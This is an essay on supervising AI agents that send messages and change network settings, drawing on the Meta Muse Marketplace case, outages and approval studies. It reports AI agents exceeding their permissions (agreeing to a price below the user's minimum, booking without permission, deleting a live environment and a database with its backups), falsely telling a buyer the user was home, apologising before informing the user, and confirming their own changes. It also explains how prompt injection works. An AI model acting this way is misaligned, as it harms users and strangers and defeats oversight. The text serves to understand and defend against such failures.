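Software can reliably enforce limits on recipients because an email address either is on a list or isn't. Commitments are harder to limit. "Happy to do the same as last year" commits the firm to a price without containing a number, so a filter that searches for currency signs would miss it. Catching it requires an automated check of the message's meaning, which costs money. According to *Cost-Efficient Privacy Enforcement for Email-Generating LLM Agents under Strategic Information Requests*, systems often send a rejected draft back to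 the main model for repair and then check it again. The paper proposes using a local program for the repairs and keeping a final check as an option for high-risk messages.

With the figures above, correcting mistakes afterwards takes less time than checking every reply if fewer than one reply in 120 is wrong. This comparison covers only errors that an hour's work can repair, which excludes most disclosures. A correction is also another message in the manager's name, written by an assistant that has just made a mistake, so it should wait for approval even if the first message didn't.

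### The Marketplace sale

Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, learned about several of these problems in one evening. In late September 2026, he put Muse in charge of his Facebook Marketplace listings as an experiment. Without his knowledge, Muse accepted an offer for a keyboard, gave the buyer the address of his building and arranged a pickup between eight and ten that night. His "allow always" setting had let it send the address.

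NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reconstructs the evening from Robb's screenshots. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 and sent several messages. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", though Robb was out. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. According to the Czech technology site Smartmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, Muse then apologised to the buyer from Robb's account and only afterwards told Robb what had happened.

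At first it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its authority. David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, said Meta would investigate. He added that in similar reports, Meta had consistently found that Muse followed instructions and asked for permission correctly. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, pointed out that this did not establish what had happened in Robb's case.

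By late October, Singleton had said the review found "no breach of privacy controls", according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). Robb learned that his standing permission had covered the address, though he had expected Muse to ask again before it accepted an offer or arranged a visit. He says Meta will make the permission prompt clearer.

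Muse also exceeded its permissions when it suggested to a buyer of another item that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged the error, according to the Associated Press report *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). A clearer prompt might have kept Muse from disclosing the address, but it would not have prevented the pricing error, because Robb had already stated his minimum. Enforcing the minimum in software might have helped.

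Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* attributes the problem to a gap between permission for a task and approval of each action within it. Selling a keyboard involves agreeing on a price, telling a stranger where to come, and being there at the agreed time. Robb's setting had a single permission for sending Marketplace messages, which covered both telling a buyer the keyboard was still available and inviting a stranger to his building.

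Meta's other safeguards did not stop these messages. *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email, and that nothing it does reaches the internet without approval from Sentinel, a separate AI agent. But Robb had already approved Marketplace messages. If Sentinel worked as Meta describes, it approved both the address and the false claim that he was at home.

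Asking about every message would have defeated the purpose of the experiment. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta's executives were aware of approval fatigue. Muse's permissions can be limited to one task, service, transaction or period of time. Those limits might not have helped here, because the invitation was part of the transaction Robb had delegated.

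A better rule would let the assistant answer questions freely and ask for approval once, when a deal is ready. The request would show the price, buyer, address and time together, and Robb could have answered it in half a minute. He set a similar rule afterwards, telling Muse not to agree to any pickup without checking with him. But that rule was also just an instruction, and Muse had already failed to follow his instruction on the minimum price.

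The 9:27 message needs a separate rule, because approving the deal would not have made the message true. An assistant that can't tell where its supervisor is should not be able to say that the supervisor is at the door. A ten-minute veto window would have held the message until 9:37, one minute before the buyer left, and Robb would still have had to look at his phone to veto it.

The apology went out before Robb knew about the visit, so he had no say in how to repair the damage. He and the buyer eventually cleared things up, and Smartmania reports that the buyer came back and bought something else.

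### Unwanted messages inside Meta

Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted actions by Muse since its September launch. Reuters reported in *Not a-Muse-d!*, published in The Straits Times, that employees had received messages about childcare they had not requested, products they had not ordered and bank balances that were not theirs. One employee, who said he had never discussed banking with Muse, received two balances at the end of a message about fishing weather. Another reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission.

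Some employees feared that Muse was mixing up accounts and exposing other users' data. Meta called the examples "isolated incidents." It said that many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations, details the model had made up, and that it had already addressed them. Reuters could not establish whether the bank details were real. In late September, a member of the Muse team had described a similar report from a user as a glitch that was fixed the same day.

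The posts can't show how common such messages are, because many came from a group where employees report problems and more than 10 million people had downloaded the app. Most of the examples concern messages to Muse's users, who could see that something was wrong. If the same text appeared in an email to a client, the manager might not see it. An invented balance would mislead the client, and a stranger's real balance would also expose that person's finances. An automated check that compared outgoing figures with the user's records could stop both.

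Reuters also found that permissions can give an assistant more access than users expect. With staff from the messaging service Signal and the AI Now Institute, it showed that Muse could read Signal messages on an Android phone through its general access to notifications. An Inc. Magazine columnist had made a similar complaint about his own texts, but Meta disputes it.

### Instructions inside incoming mail

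An email assistant reads messages from anyone who knows the address, and some may contain instructions. The assistant can mistake these for its user's wishes, a problem known as prompt injection. Microsoft explains in its developer documentation that a model cannot distinguish its developer's instructions from instructions in the data it reads. A human secretary who opened a letter telling them to send the client list to a stranger would know the letter didn't come from the manager.

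Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore looks at what an assistant could do if such text misled it. It names three properties:

- The assistant processes input from untrusted sources.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Under Meta's rule, an assistant may have at most two of these three properties in one session. If it needs all three, it should not act without human approval or "another reliable means of validation". The office assistant has all three from nine to five, because it reads mail from strangers, searches the manager's mailbox and sends replies. The rule therefore allows on-the-loop supervision of ordinary email only if something more reliable than the assistant checks outgoing messages.

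Removing any one of these properties prevents a hostile message from leading to a harmful result. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, but a firm wants to hear from new clients. It could work without private data, but then it couldn't look up an order. For most offices, the practical choice is to let the assistant read everything but send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. A misled assistant can still write a bad draft, but it can't send private information to whoever planted the instruction. The manager has to provide the list of trusted recipients, since a sender could use a message to recommend themselves.

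Designers can also build the separation into the software. One part reads the client's email and passes on only a few fixed fields, such as a product and a delivery date. Another part, which has no access to the email, writes and sends the reply. This works well for appointments and orders but poorly for a complaint, where the answer depends on the client's exact words. Microsoft's experimental FIDES feature has the same purpose. It uses fixed rules, not a model's judgement, to determine which untrusted data may influence which sensitive tools.

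Meta acknowledges that these measures don't prevent ordinary mistakes, and an approval step fails if the user confirms without reading. Robb's buyer asked normal questions about a keyboard and planted no instructions.

### Whether the other party should know

The buyer had no reliable way to tell which messages came from Robb and which from software. Smartmania reports that Robb later suggested labelling automatic replies "Sent By Muse". If the 9:27 message had carried that label, the buyer might have asked for proof that somebody was home, or left earlier.

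A label saying that an AI assistant sent a message lets recipients adjust how much they rely on it and ask for a person when it matters. It also tells them that software is reading what they write, which Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech told the Associated Press happens whether or not they agreed to it. But people would soon ignore a label on every appointment confirmation, as they do legal footers, and it might encourage those who want private details to try to get them from the software. The case for a label is strongest when the recipient is about to spend money, travel or disclose something.

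So far, websites are getting more help than people in recognising AI agents. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, reported that Muse began signing a small share of its web requests around October 12 so that sites could recognise it.

Disclosure laws cover part of the problem. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty falls on the developer, not the person in whose name the message is sent. California prohibits using a bot to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to promote a sale, but the law requires intent to mislead, so it may not cover a seller who never thought about labeling the bot. A 2025 Maine law goes further, requiring clear notice in consumer trade whenever a chatbot could mislead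 a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human.

### Who is bound by the message

Labeling a message as AI-generated doesn't release the sender from responsibility for it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, and it refused the refund. Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal disagreed, held the airline responsible for all the information on its website and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

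The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. By the same reasoning, a client who lost money by relying on the office assistant's wrong answer could have a claim even if no contract resulted. However, the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and a company's public chatbot differs somewhat from an assistant writing from one person's mailbox.

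US law deals more directly with contracts. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law. Under the act, a program that acts without a person reviewing each step (an "electronic agent") can form a contract even if nobody knew what it was doing. The manager therefore can't get out of an agreement just by showing they never saw reply 23. Ordinary contract law still determines whether the reply was a binding offer and whether the price was so obviously wrong that the client should have noticed.

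The act also lets individuals cancel the effect of a mistake they make when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the agent offered no chance to prevent or correct it. They must report the mistake promptly and return anything received. The act has no matching provision for a person whose own agent made the mistake. The right to cancel gives a firm another reason to have its assistant restate an order and ask the client to confirm it, because the client can then correct a mistake before the firm delivers.

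Contracts between users and technology companies usually put the risk on the user. Muse's terms hold users responsible for its actions, according to The Straits Times. The *Terms of Service* of Unity, which makes software for game developers, treat a breach by an AI agent using a customer's account as the customer's own. Such terms don't bind a buyer or client who never agreed to them. A buyer or client can still seek compensation from the person whose name was on the message, and that person may then have little chance of recovering the money from the assistant's developer.

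## Supervising changes to networks and other equipment

A wrong router setting is usually easier to undo than a wrong email, but it can break the connection the manager needs to undo it. Network engineers faced this problem long before AI assistants, and most of their methods work whether a person or a program makes the change.

### One router change, step by step

Suppose the firm now has six branches, each with a router connected to an old internet line and a new fibre one. Video calls keep freezing. The manager, who works at head office, asks the assistant to move the calls to the fibre line at every branch and leave everything else alone.

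| Step | What happens | Who judges it better |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | The assistant turns the request into a list of requirements | The manager |
| Configuration | It writes about thirty lines of commands for each router | Software, for the most part |
| Syntax check | A program rejects commands the router wouldn't understand | Software |
| Simulation | A program works out where traffic would go and compares this with the requirements | Software |
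| Trial | One branch gets the change | The manager, who picks the branch and the hour |
| Wider release | Two more branches follow, then the last three | Software, which can stop as soon as something gets worse |
| Measurement | Software compares calls and connections before and after | Software for the figures, people for the reasons |
| Rollback | The routers reload their saved settings | Software, unless the change deleted something |

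The manager is most useful at the start. The instruction "Leave everything else alone" doesn't cover what should happen if the fibre line fails. The assistant might propose four requirements: calls use the fibre line, other traffic uses the old one, each line takes over if the other fails, and head office can always reach every router. A manager with no training in networks can read that in a minute and add what is missing, such as a card terminal that works only over the old line. People easily forget the head office requirement because they rarely think of their own access as part of the job.

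Reading the commands is a much worse use of the manager's time. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie et al., 2026) describes a task in which traffic for certain addresses has to take a particular route. The configuration must pick out the right addresses and make one route look longer than another by the right amount, and it must do this on the right router, on the right connection and in the right direction. A mistake in any of these can send traffic the wrong way even if the router accepts every command.

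A small configuration error can also do a lot of damage. In the 231 faulty configurations used in *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026), the faults affected less than 1% of the lines on average but broke up to half of the networks' requirements.

A syntax check won't find such faults, but simulation often will. Batfish, the program that Asadli and colleagues used, reads the settings of every router and calculates how the routers would forward traffic together. It then tests each requirement as a statement that is either true or false, such as "this router can reach these addresses". It won't check a requirement that is missing from the manager's list. Its model of the network can also differ from the real network, and this kind of analysis can't diagnose faults that come and go or only slow traffic down, which may well include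 freezing video calls.

A trial on real equipment is therefore still necessary. OpenAI described an outage that began with a configuration change. The change had worked in staging, a copy of the live system used for tests, but the live system behaved differently. The manager can reduce the harm from a failed trial by choosing a branch and time with little activity. The manager may know things that the assistant doesn't, such as that branch four runs the payroll on Tuesdays.

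Releasing a change in stages limits the damage if the trial missed something. In February 2026, a new clean-up program at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, mistakenly began withdrawing customers' internet addresses. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, report that it withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 address blocks before an engineer shut it down. The rest were unaffected because the program worked through the blocks gradually. Cloudflare now plans an automatic "circuit breaker" to stop changes that spread too fast or too widely. Software suits this task because it only involves counting, and a person would have to watch constantly.

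Interpreting the measurements is harder to automate. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, rates AI as superhuman at reading logs but still weak at telling a cause from a coincidence. If calls improve at noon, the reason may be the fibre line, or it may be that fewer people are using the network during lunch.

Rollback is fairly quick when a change has only altered settings. On July 14, 2026, a change to how OpenAI routed web traffic overloaded part of its capacity, and reversing it ended the disruption after about 40 minutes. Recovery took longer at Cloudflare, where engineers stopped the faulty program at 18:46 but didn't restore the last addresses until 23:03, because the program had also deleted their settings.

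### How accurately models configure networks

NetConfArena tests AI models on emulated networks of several routers that run software from real manufacturers. A model can read the settings, change them, run diagnostic commands, wait for the network to settle and submit its work. Hidden tests then check where the traffic goes, and an attempt succeeds only if it passes them all. Liu and colleagues collected 3,840 attempts at 480 tasks.

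Assistants built on the strongest models solved many of the tasks, but their reliability varied by setting. The weaker ones often failed because they used values other than those given in the task, planned badly, or gave up after an unexpected response. These failures had little to do with knowing the commands. Giving up is a problem for a supervisor because it can leave a network half changed.

Repairing a large network that is already faulty is harder. Asadli and colleagues used a benchmark called Cornetto, which Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, introduced. Its networks have between 20 and 754 devices and up to 200,000 lines of configuration, with as many as eight faults at once. Two scores measure each repair:

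- Fix score = F / (F + U + R)
- Regression = R / (F + U + R)

Here F is the number of broken requirements that the repair restored, U is the number still broken, and R is the number of working requirements that the repair broke. The table shows results for two models, with and without access to the verification program during the repair.

| Model and arrangement | Fix score | Regression |
|---|---|---|
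| GPT-5 mini, no verification during the work | 45.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, with verification | 40.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5 mini, with verification and the whole problem supplied at the start | 49.1% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no verification during the work | 18.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with verification | 20.0% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with verification and the whole problem supplied at the start | 14.8% | 8.3% |

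In the first row, GPT-5 mini restored about 45 of every 100 requirements that were broken before or after the repair, left about 50 broken and newly broke about 4. Verification reduced new breakage by about 70% for GPT-5 mini and by almost half for Qwen. With verification, GPT-5 mini also restored fewer requirements, probably because the extra checks made it more cautious.

Under on-the-loop supervision, it seems better for the assistant to leave a fault unrepaired than to risk breaking something else. The manager knows about the existing fault but may not find out about a new one until a branch calls.

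These are small models, far behind the best ones available in late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of what a current assistant could do. The benefit of verification is more likely to carry over to current assistants. But the benchmark is easier than office work in one respect, because the models can look up exactly which requirements are broken, while an office assistant often has only a complaint that the internet is slow.

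### A change that undoes itself

Even careful tests can miss a mistake that locks the supervisor out. Many professional routers have a safeguard against such lockouts in NETCONF, a standard that lets software read and change network devices' settings. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published NETCONF as RFC 6241 in June 2011.

Software normally makes new settings permanent with a single command, called a commit. A confirmed commit applies the settings at once but starts a timer on the device. Unless a second, ordinary commit arrives before the timer runs out, the device must restore the old settings, according to the text of the standard in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2013). The timer runs for 600 seconds unless the person or program making the change sets another value. The device also restores the old settings if it restarts before the second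 commit.

Suppose the assistant makes a mistake in the routing rule for branch four:

- At 11:00, working from head office, it sends the rule as a confirmed commit. The rule should apply only to video calls, but it applies to all traffic, including the router's own replies to head office.
- A moment later, the connection to the router freezes. The replies now leave by the fibre line, and the fibre provider discards them because they carry an address that belongs to the old line.
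- Neither the manager nor the assistant hears from the router, so neither confirms the change.
- At 11:10 the timer runs out and the router restores its old settings. Its replies take the old line again, and the manager can log in and look for the mistake.

The router maker Juniper describes the same recovery in *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF*. The router can recover without outside help because the timer and the old settings are both on the device. Without them, the manager would need out-of-band access to the branch.

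The timer resembles the ten-minute delay on outgoing email, except that the device undoes the change if the manager does nothing. This makes it much safer when the manager is away, but also more of a nuisance. A manager who looks at the phone once an hour would confirm about one change in six in time, and the routers would undo the other five even if nothing was wrong with those changes.

A longer timer would help with that, but it would also make a lockout last longer. It is simplest to make rare changes while the manager is at a desk, but if changes are frequent, the firm will want software to confirm them.

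### What the timer misses

Letting the assistant confirm its own change can defeat the purpose of confirmation. Suppose the assistant runs on a computer inside branch four. Its connection to the router uses neither internet line, so the bad rule doesn't affect it. It gets a normal reply, confirms the change five seconds later and reports success, while the manager at head office can no longer reach the router. The timer can no longer undo the change. Wording proposed in IETF's *Errata Held for Document Update* makes explicit that a successful confirmation cannot be reverted.

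The confirmation should come from a system that can detect the harm. A small program at head office could try to log in to the branch router and place a test call, then confirm the change only if both work. The standard allows a confirmation from a different connection if the original commit included a token, a kind of password for that change. Nokia's router manual describes this option, which also stops the router from undoing the change when the session that made it ends.

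However, whoever sends the original commit chooses the token, so an assistant with direct access to the router could still confirm its own work. A better arrangement is for the assistant to have no direct access and instead submit its proposed settings to the program at head office, which would send the commit, run the tests and withhold the token from the assistant.

Even an independent check can miss harm that begins after the change is confirmed. Cloudflare finished deploying its faulty clean-up program at 17:46. The program began withdrawing addresses at 17:56, and engineers were investigating the failures by 18:13. A ten-minute timer started at deployment would have expired just as the withdrawals began, and any test before then would have passed.

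Problems can also appear weeks after a change. On November 13, 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. Its contractor L3Harris had been replacing an ageing copper connection with fibre in El Dorado, Arkansas, as a routine job. When the new router there went live, equipment in Amarillo, Texas, also began to flood the network. IBTimes UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt* reports that the Amarillo equipment was itself a replacement, about three weeks old. The owner of the El Dorado router's manufacturer said the router had worked as the installer configured it.

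On December 1, the head of the FAA told Congress that installing a new router on a flawed fibre line had caused the air traffic disruption, according to Scripps News' *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026). No AI assistant was reported to be involved, but one could easily make a change like this.

A supervisor would have had little warning of the fault. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the US transportation secretary said L3Harris had done the same work thousands of times. But a supervisor could have chosen a better time. The fault occurred at 3:30 p.m. and would have stopped far fewer flights at 3:30 a.m. The FAA usually did such work by day at remote sites and by night at major facilities, and it has said it will reconsider this practice.

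The timer also covers only one device. If the assistant changes all six branch routers and confirms four, the other two go back to their old settings, leaving the firm with an untested mix of old and new settings. The program that confirms the changes should cancel all of them if any one fails.

### Facebook in 2021 and AWS in 2025

Facebook, now Meta, lost all its services for about six hours on October 4, 2021. Facebook (2021) explained that during routine maintenance, engineers issued a command meant to assess the available capacity of the backbone, the network that joins its data centres. The command instead took down every connection in the backbone. A program that audits such commands should have stopped it, but a bug let it through.

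Facebook's DNS servers, which provide the addresses of its services, could no longer reach the data centres, so they withdrew their own addresses from the internet. As a result, nobody could find Facebook even though the DNS servers were still running. Engineers lost both their normal remote access and their out-of-band access. The company had to send people to the data centres, where tight physical security slowed them down.

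An approval prompt would probably not have helped, because it would have described the command as a measurement. A supervisor could have done more beforehand by limiting each command to a few routers, so that a failure of the audit program could not affect them all. The security researcher Fred Cohen made this point in *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* in Communications of the ACM: "No single act should have this level of consequence." The supervisor could also have switched off the main network in a drill, which is the only way to be sure that the out-of-band access doesn't depend on it. A timer on each router might have restored the backbone even without that access.

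The office has a small version of this problem. If the manager's emergency access to a branch router is through a mobile app that needs the branch's own internet line, the app will not work when that line is down and the manager needs to reach the router.

In the outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) on October 19 and 20, 2025, nobody issued a bad command. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the software that keeps the DNS records of DynamoDB, a large database service, up to date. One program writes plans that list which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect independently, so that one can carry on if another fails. The outage developed like this:

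- One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, and then ran into unusual delays.
- A second Enactor put a much newer plan into effect and began to delete old ones.
- The first Enactor, still relying on its earlier check, replaced the new plan with its old one.
- The second Enactor deleted that old plan, which removed every address from DynamoDB's main record. The automation could not repair the empty record.

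The outage began at 11:48 p.m. Engineers took 50 minutes to identify the DNS problem and another 107 to restore the records. Other AWS services took until the following afternoon to recover. The system that manages AWS's physical servers became so overloaded that it could make no progress, and the engineers had no established procedure for that.

No supervisor could have caught the mistake as it happened, because each Enactor was doing a normal job. A software rule against deleting a plan in use would have helped, along with a fresh check just before each change. An office assistant needs to make the same kind of check. If it finds at eleven that nobody is on a call, then waits 15 minutes for a slow router, it should check for calls again before it changes anything.

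People were more useful during the recovery. AWS's automatic health checks were switching healthy equipment off and on because they tested new machines before those machines had working network connections. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic response, which brought the healthy equipment back. AWS also disabled the faulty DNS automation worldwide until it could add protections. A supervisor can intervene this way only if the equipment still works with the automation off and somebody knows how to run it.

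### When an AI assistant makes the change

In December 2025, an AWS system that customers use was interrupted after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding assistant, make changes. According to The Standard, the Financial Times reported in early 2026 that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

Amazon disputed the story. It said the event was extremely limited, affecting only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer got in touch about it. These claims don't contradict the reported length, since a minor service can be down for 13 hours without much notice. The newspaper's sources also described a second AI-related outage. Amazon says it is "entirely false" that a second event affected AWS, while The Decoder quotes a narrower statement that the second incident did not affect a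 "customer facing AWS service".

The two sides also disagree about the cause. Amazon blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and says the same thing could have happened with any tool. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant's mistake* reports that, according to people familiar with the incident, Kiro normally needs approval from two people before its changes go live, but it had inherited its operator's wider permissions. In both accounts, the permissions were too broad.

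Amazon is right that a person with those permissions could have done the same damage. But few engineers would delete a live system in order to change it, so broad permissions are more dangerous when given to an assistant that might. A supervisor could have given Kiro its own account with narrower permissions. The approval rule should also depend on the action, so that deleting a live system requires two people, no matter who requests it. Amazon has since moved in this direction by requiring peer review for access to live systems.

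A more destructive case followed in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. ITPro's *Agent 009… the nine-second warning* reports that an AI agent deleted the company's entire live database and its backups in nine seconds while trying to complete an assigned task. When the founder asked why, the agent replied that it had "guessed instead of verifying". That answer is weak evidence, because a model can produce a plausible explanation without access to what caused its behaviour. The speed of the deletion matters more, because even a supervisor watching the screen would hardly have had time to understand the command. The loss of the backups also ruled out an easy rollback.

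The firm should keep saved router settings where the assistant can read them but not change or delete them. Otherwise a single mistake can erase both the working settings and the copy needed to restore them. The same precaution applies to databases, such as the one PocketOS lost.

An assistant can also cause an outage by giving inaccurate advice. In March 2026, Amazon investigated a series of failures on its retail website. According to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), one involved inaccurate advice that an AI agent had taken from an old internal wiki. A person who receives such advice may not know that its source is out of date, so the assistant should show the source and when it was last revised.

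*A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by November 2026, IT departments were hurrying to fix security flaws that AI had uncovered, and that some of the fixes caused outages. A slow release leaves more devices open to attack but gives more time to notice a bad fix. The supervisor has to make this trade-off because the release software has no information on how likely an attack is. For a firm with six branches, a one-hour trial at one branch would usually be a sensible compromise.

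### How far telecoms operators have gone

Phone and internet companies have a scale for how much of this work they leave to software. The industry association TM Forum defines six levels:

| Level | Name | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual | People run the network with some help from monitoring tools |
| 1 | Assisted | Software carries out repetitive tasks that people have set up |
| 2 | Partial | Software runs some parts of the network under fixed conditions |
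| 3 | Conditional | Software adapts to changes in some areas but still relies on human oversight |
| 4 | High | Software observes, analyses, decides and acts in selected scenarios; people help set the goals |
| 5 | Full | Software does all of this, including setting the goals, in every scenario |

TM Forum scores awareness, analysis, decision and execution separately, much as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens did with their four stages. It adds a fifth item, intent, which is the goal the network should pursue. At Level 4 people still help set the intent, as when the office manager decides that video calls matter most and leaves the rest to the assistant.

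A Level 4 rating applies to one kind of job in one part of a network (Telecoms Tech News, 2026), though a company can easily make it sound broader. Australia's NBN Co, for instance, earned the rating in June 2026 for keeping its fixed wireless service working when the weather bends radio signals. Its system predicts the problem, finds the cause, makes a fix and rolls it back if necessary, without human intervention "in the standard operational flow". The rating doesn't show how often something falls outside that flow, or who is on duty when it does.

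By June 2026, TM Forum had awarded 40 such ratings to 17 operators. Estimates for whole companies are much lower and vary. In a TM Forum survey of 125 people at 80 companies, 21% put their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. TM Forum places most operators between Levels 2 and 3. Accenture found that 79% were still at Level 0 or 1, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*. A survey by the IBM Institute for Business Value and TM Forum found an average level of 1.9, with 6% reporting Level 4.

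Part of the disagreement probably comes from the measurements. TM Forum found its scoring tool too subjective and is revising it. Companies also have a reason to rate themselves generously, since investors and customers like to hear about automation. Ratings for single scenarios are better evidence, but they don't cover the rest of the network.

China Mobile says that reaching Level 4 in its network operations centres cut the average time to repair faults and resolve complaints by 30%, and the staff needed for back-office operations by more than 30%. But none of the 50 operators that the research firm TeckNexus follows has stopped using human reviewers for exceptions. The remaining staff therefore handle the unusual cases, with fewer routine ones to practise on.

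### An assistant for soldiers' radios

An automated network can be especially valuable in an emergency, when people have the least time to manage it. During a severe winter storm in January 2026, T-Mobile's network made about 30,000 antenna adjustments to keep customers connected. Paul Chlebo, a civilian employee of the US Army, has proposed something more ambitious for the battlefield in War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College. His proposal, written around 2019 or later, describes a capability that did not yet exist.

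Chlebo's assistant would keep track of every radio, phone and network that soldiers could use, whether military, commercial or private, and link them automatically. If a truck driver had to send a status report, the assistant would find a network in range, set up the connection and deliver the report. For a field hospital, it would help identify a building with good enough communications and then arrange the service. It would also make contracts with commercial providers on the spot.

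To do this, the assistant would need live data on all available networks, a list of every friendly unit's location and equipment, and permission to connect them without asking. Chlebo recognises that an enemy who broke into the system could learn the weaknesses of the whole force. He also warns that humans could lose control of the system and that it could then cut off all the soldiers' communications. He writes that management would then go back to being largely human-led, as it was at the time.

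Going back to managing the network by hand would be hard. Facebook's engineers knew how to do this, but they couldn't reach their network. If all their radios failed at once, soldiers would have no channel for agreeing on new frequencies, and signal officers who had relied on the assistant for years might have lost the skill of planning without it. The army would also have more devices to connect than before, because it built the system to make connecting them easier.

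A fallback has to be in place before a failure occurs. Armies already plan for lost communications by giving each unit a primary, an alternate, a contingency and an emergency method. In one of Chlebo's scenarios, the assistant helps a signal officer with these four options and sets up the connections by itself. If the assistant controls all four, one fault can disable them all. At least the emergency method should therefore use equipment that the assistant cannot control or configure, and the unit should practise using it with the assistant switched off.

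## Why people approve actions they should stop

An approval prompt is useful only if the person answering it refuses bad actions, and people often don't. The cause can be automation bias or approval fatigue, both mentioned earlier, or complacency, which means not checking because the assistant is usually right. These three causes are easy to confuse.

| Failure | What the supervisor does | A price quotation | A router change |
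|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Follows a wrong suggestion despite evidence against it | The manager remembers a price rise, but sees last year's price in the draft and assumes the assistant is right | The manager's phone shows that a channel is crowded, but the assistant recommends it, so the manager accepts |
| Complacency | Doesn't look for evidence | The manager reads the draft but doesn't open the price list | The manager accepts without checking which branch the change affects |
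| Approval fatigue | Accepts by habit | The manager accepts the thirtieth draft of the day before reading it | After ten prompts to restart equipment, the manager accepts one that erases a router's settings |

An audit log might show all six cases only as approvals, but they need different remedies. Fewer prompts would help a tired manager, but not one who trusts the assistant's prices over their own memory.

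The first two problems are much older than AI assistants. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system can do by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Later research, reviewed in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), found that people monitor reliable automation less closely and may defer to its recommendations instead of looking for evidence themselves. As a result, people are less likely to catch a mistake by a system that has usually been right.

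Checking less is often sensible. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said they checked less when little was at stake, when they were in a hurry, or when the system had been doing well. Some chose to check less, but others noticed only afterwards that they had, including one who started checking again after an AI system cited an article that didn't exist.

Approval fatigue depends more on the prompts themselves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents with AI agents and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt told them too little to judge the action (some reports involved both). *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than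 growing trust. An assistant that turned fifty approvals in a row into a standing permission might therefore be relying on approvals the manager gave out of fatigue.

### The August 2026 experiment

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest test of approval prompts. To compare human review with auto mode, its automated check, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and the command did not run either way.

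Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, which is the measured rate in the last row of the earlier worked example. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught a command, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
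| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check caught but only 5% of those it missed. A person who sees only commands that an automated check has passed may therefore be a weaker safeguard than the testers' overall refusal rate of 13.6% suggests.

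Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain the drop, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Even the early rate is below the threshold of about 26% at which approval prompts became worthwhile in the worked example.

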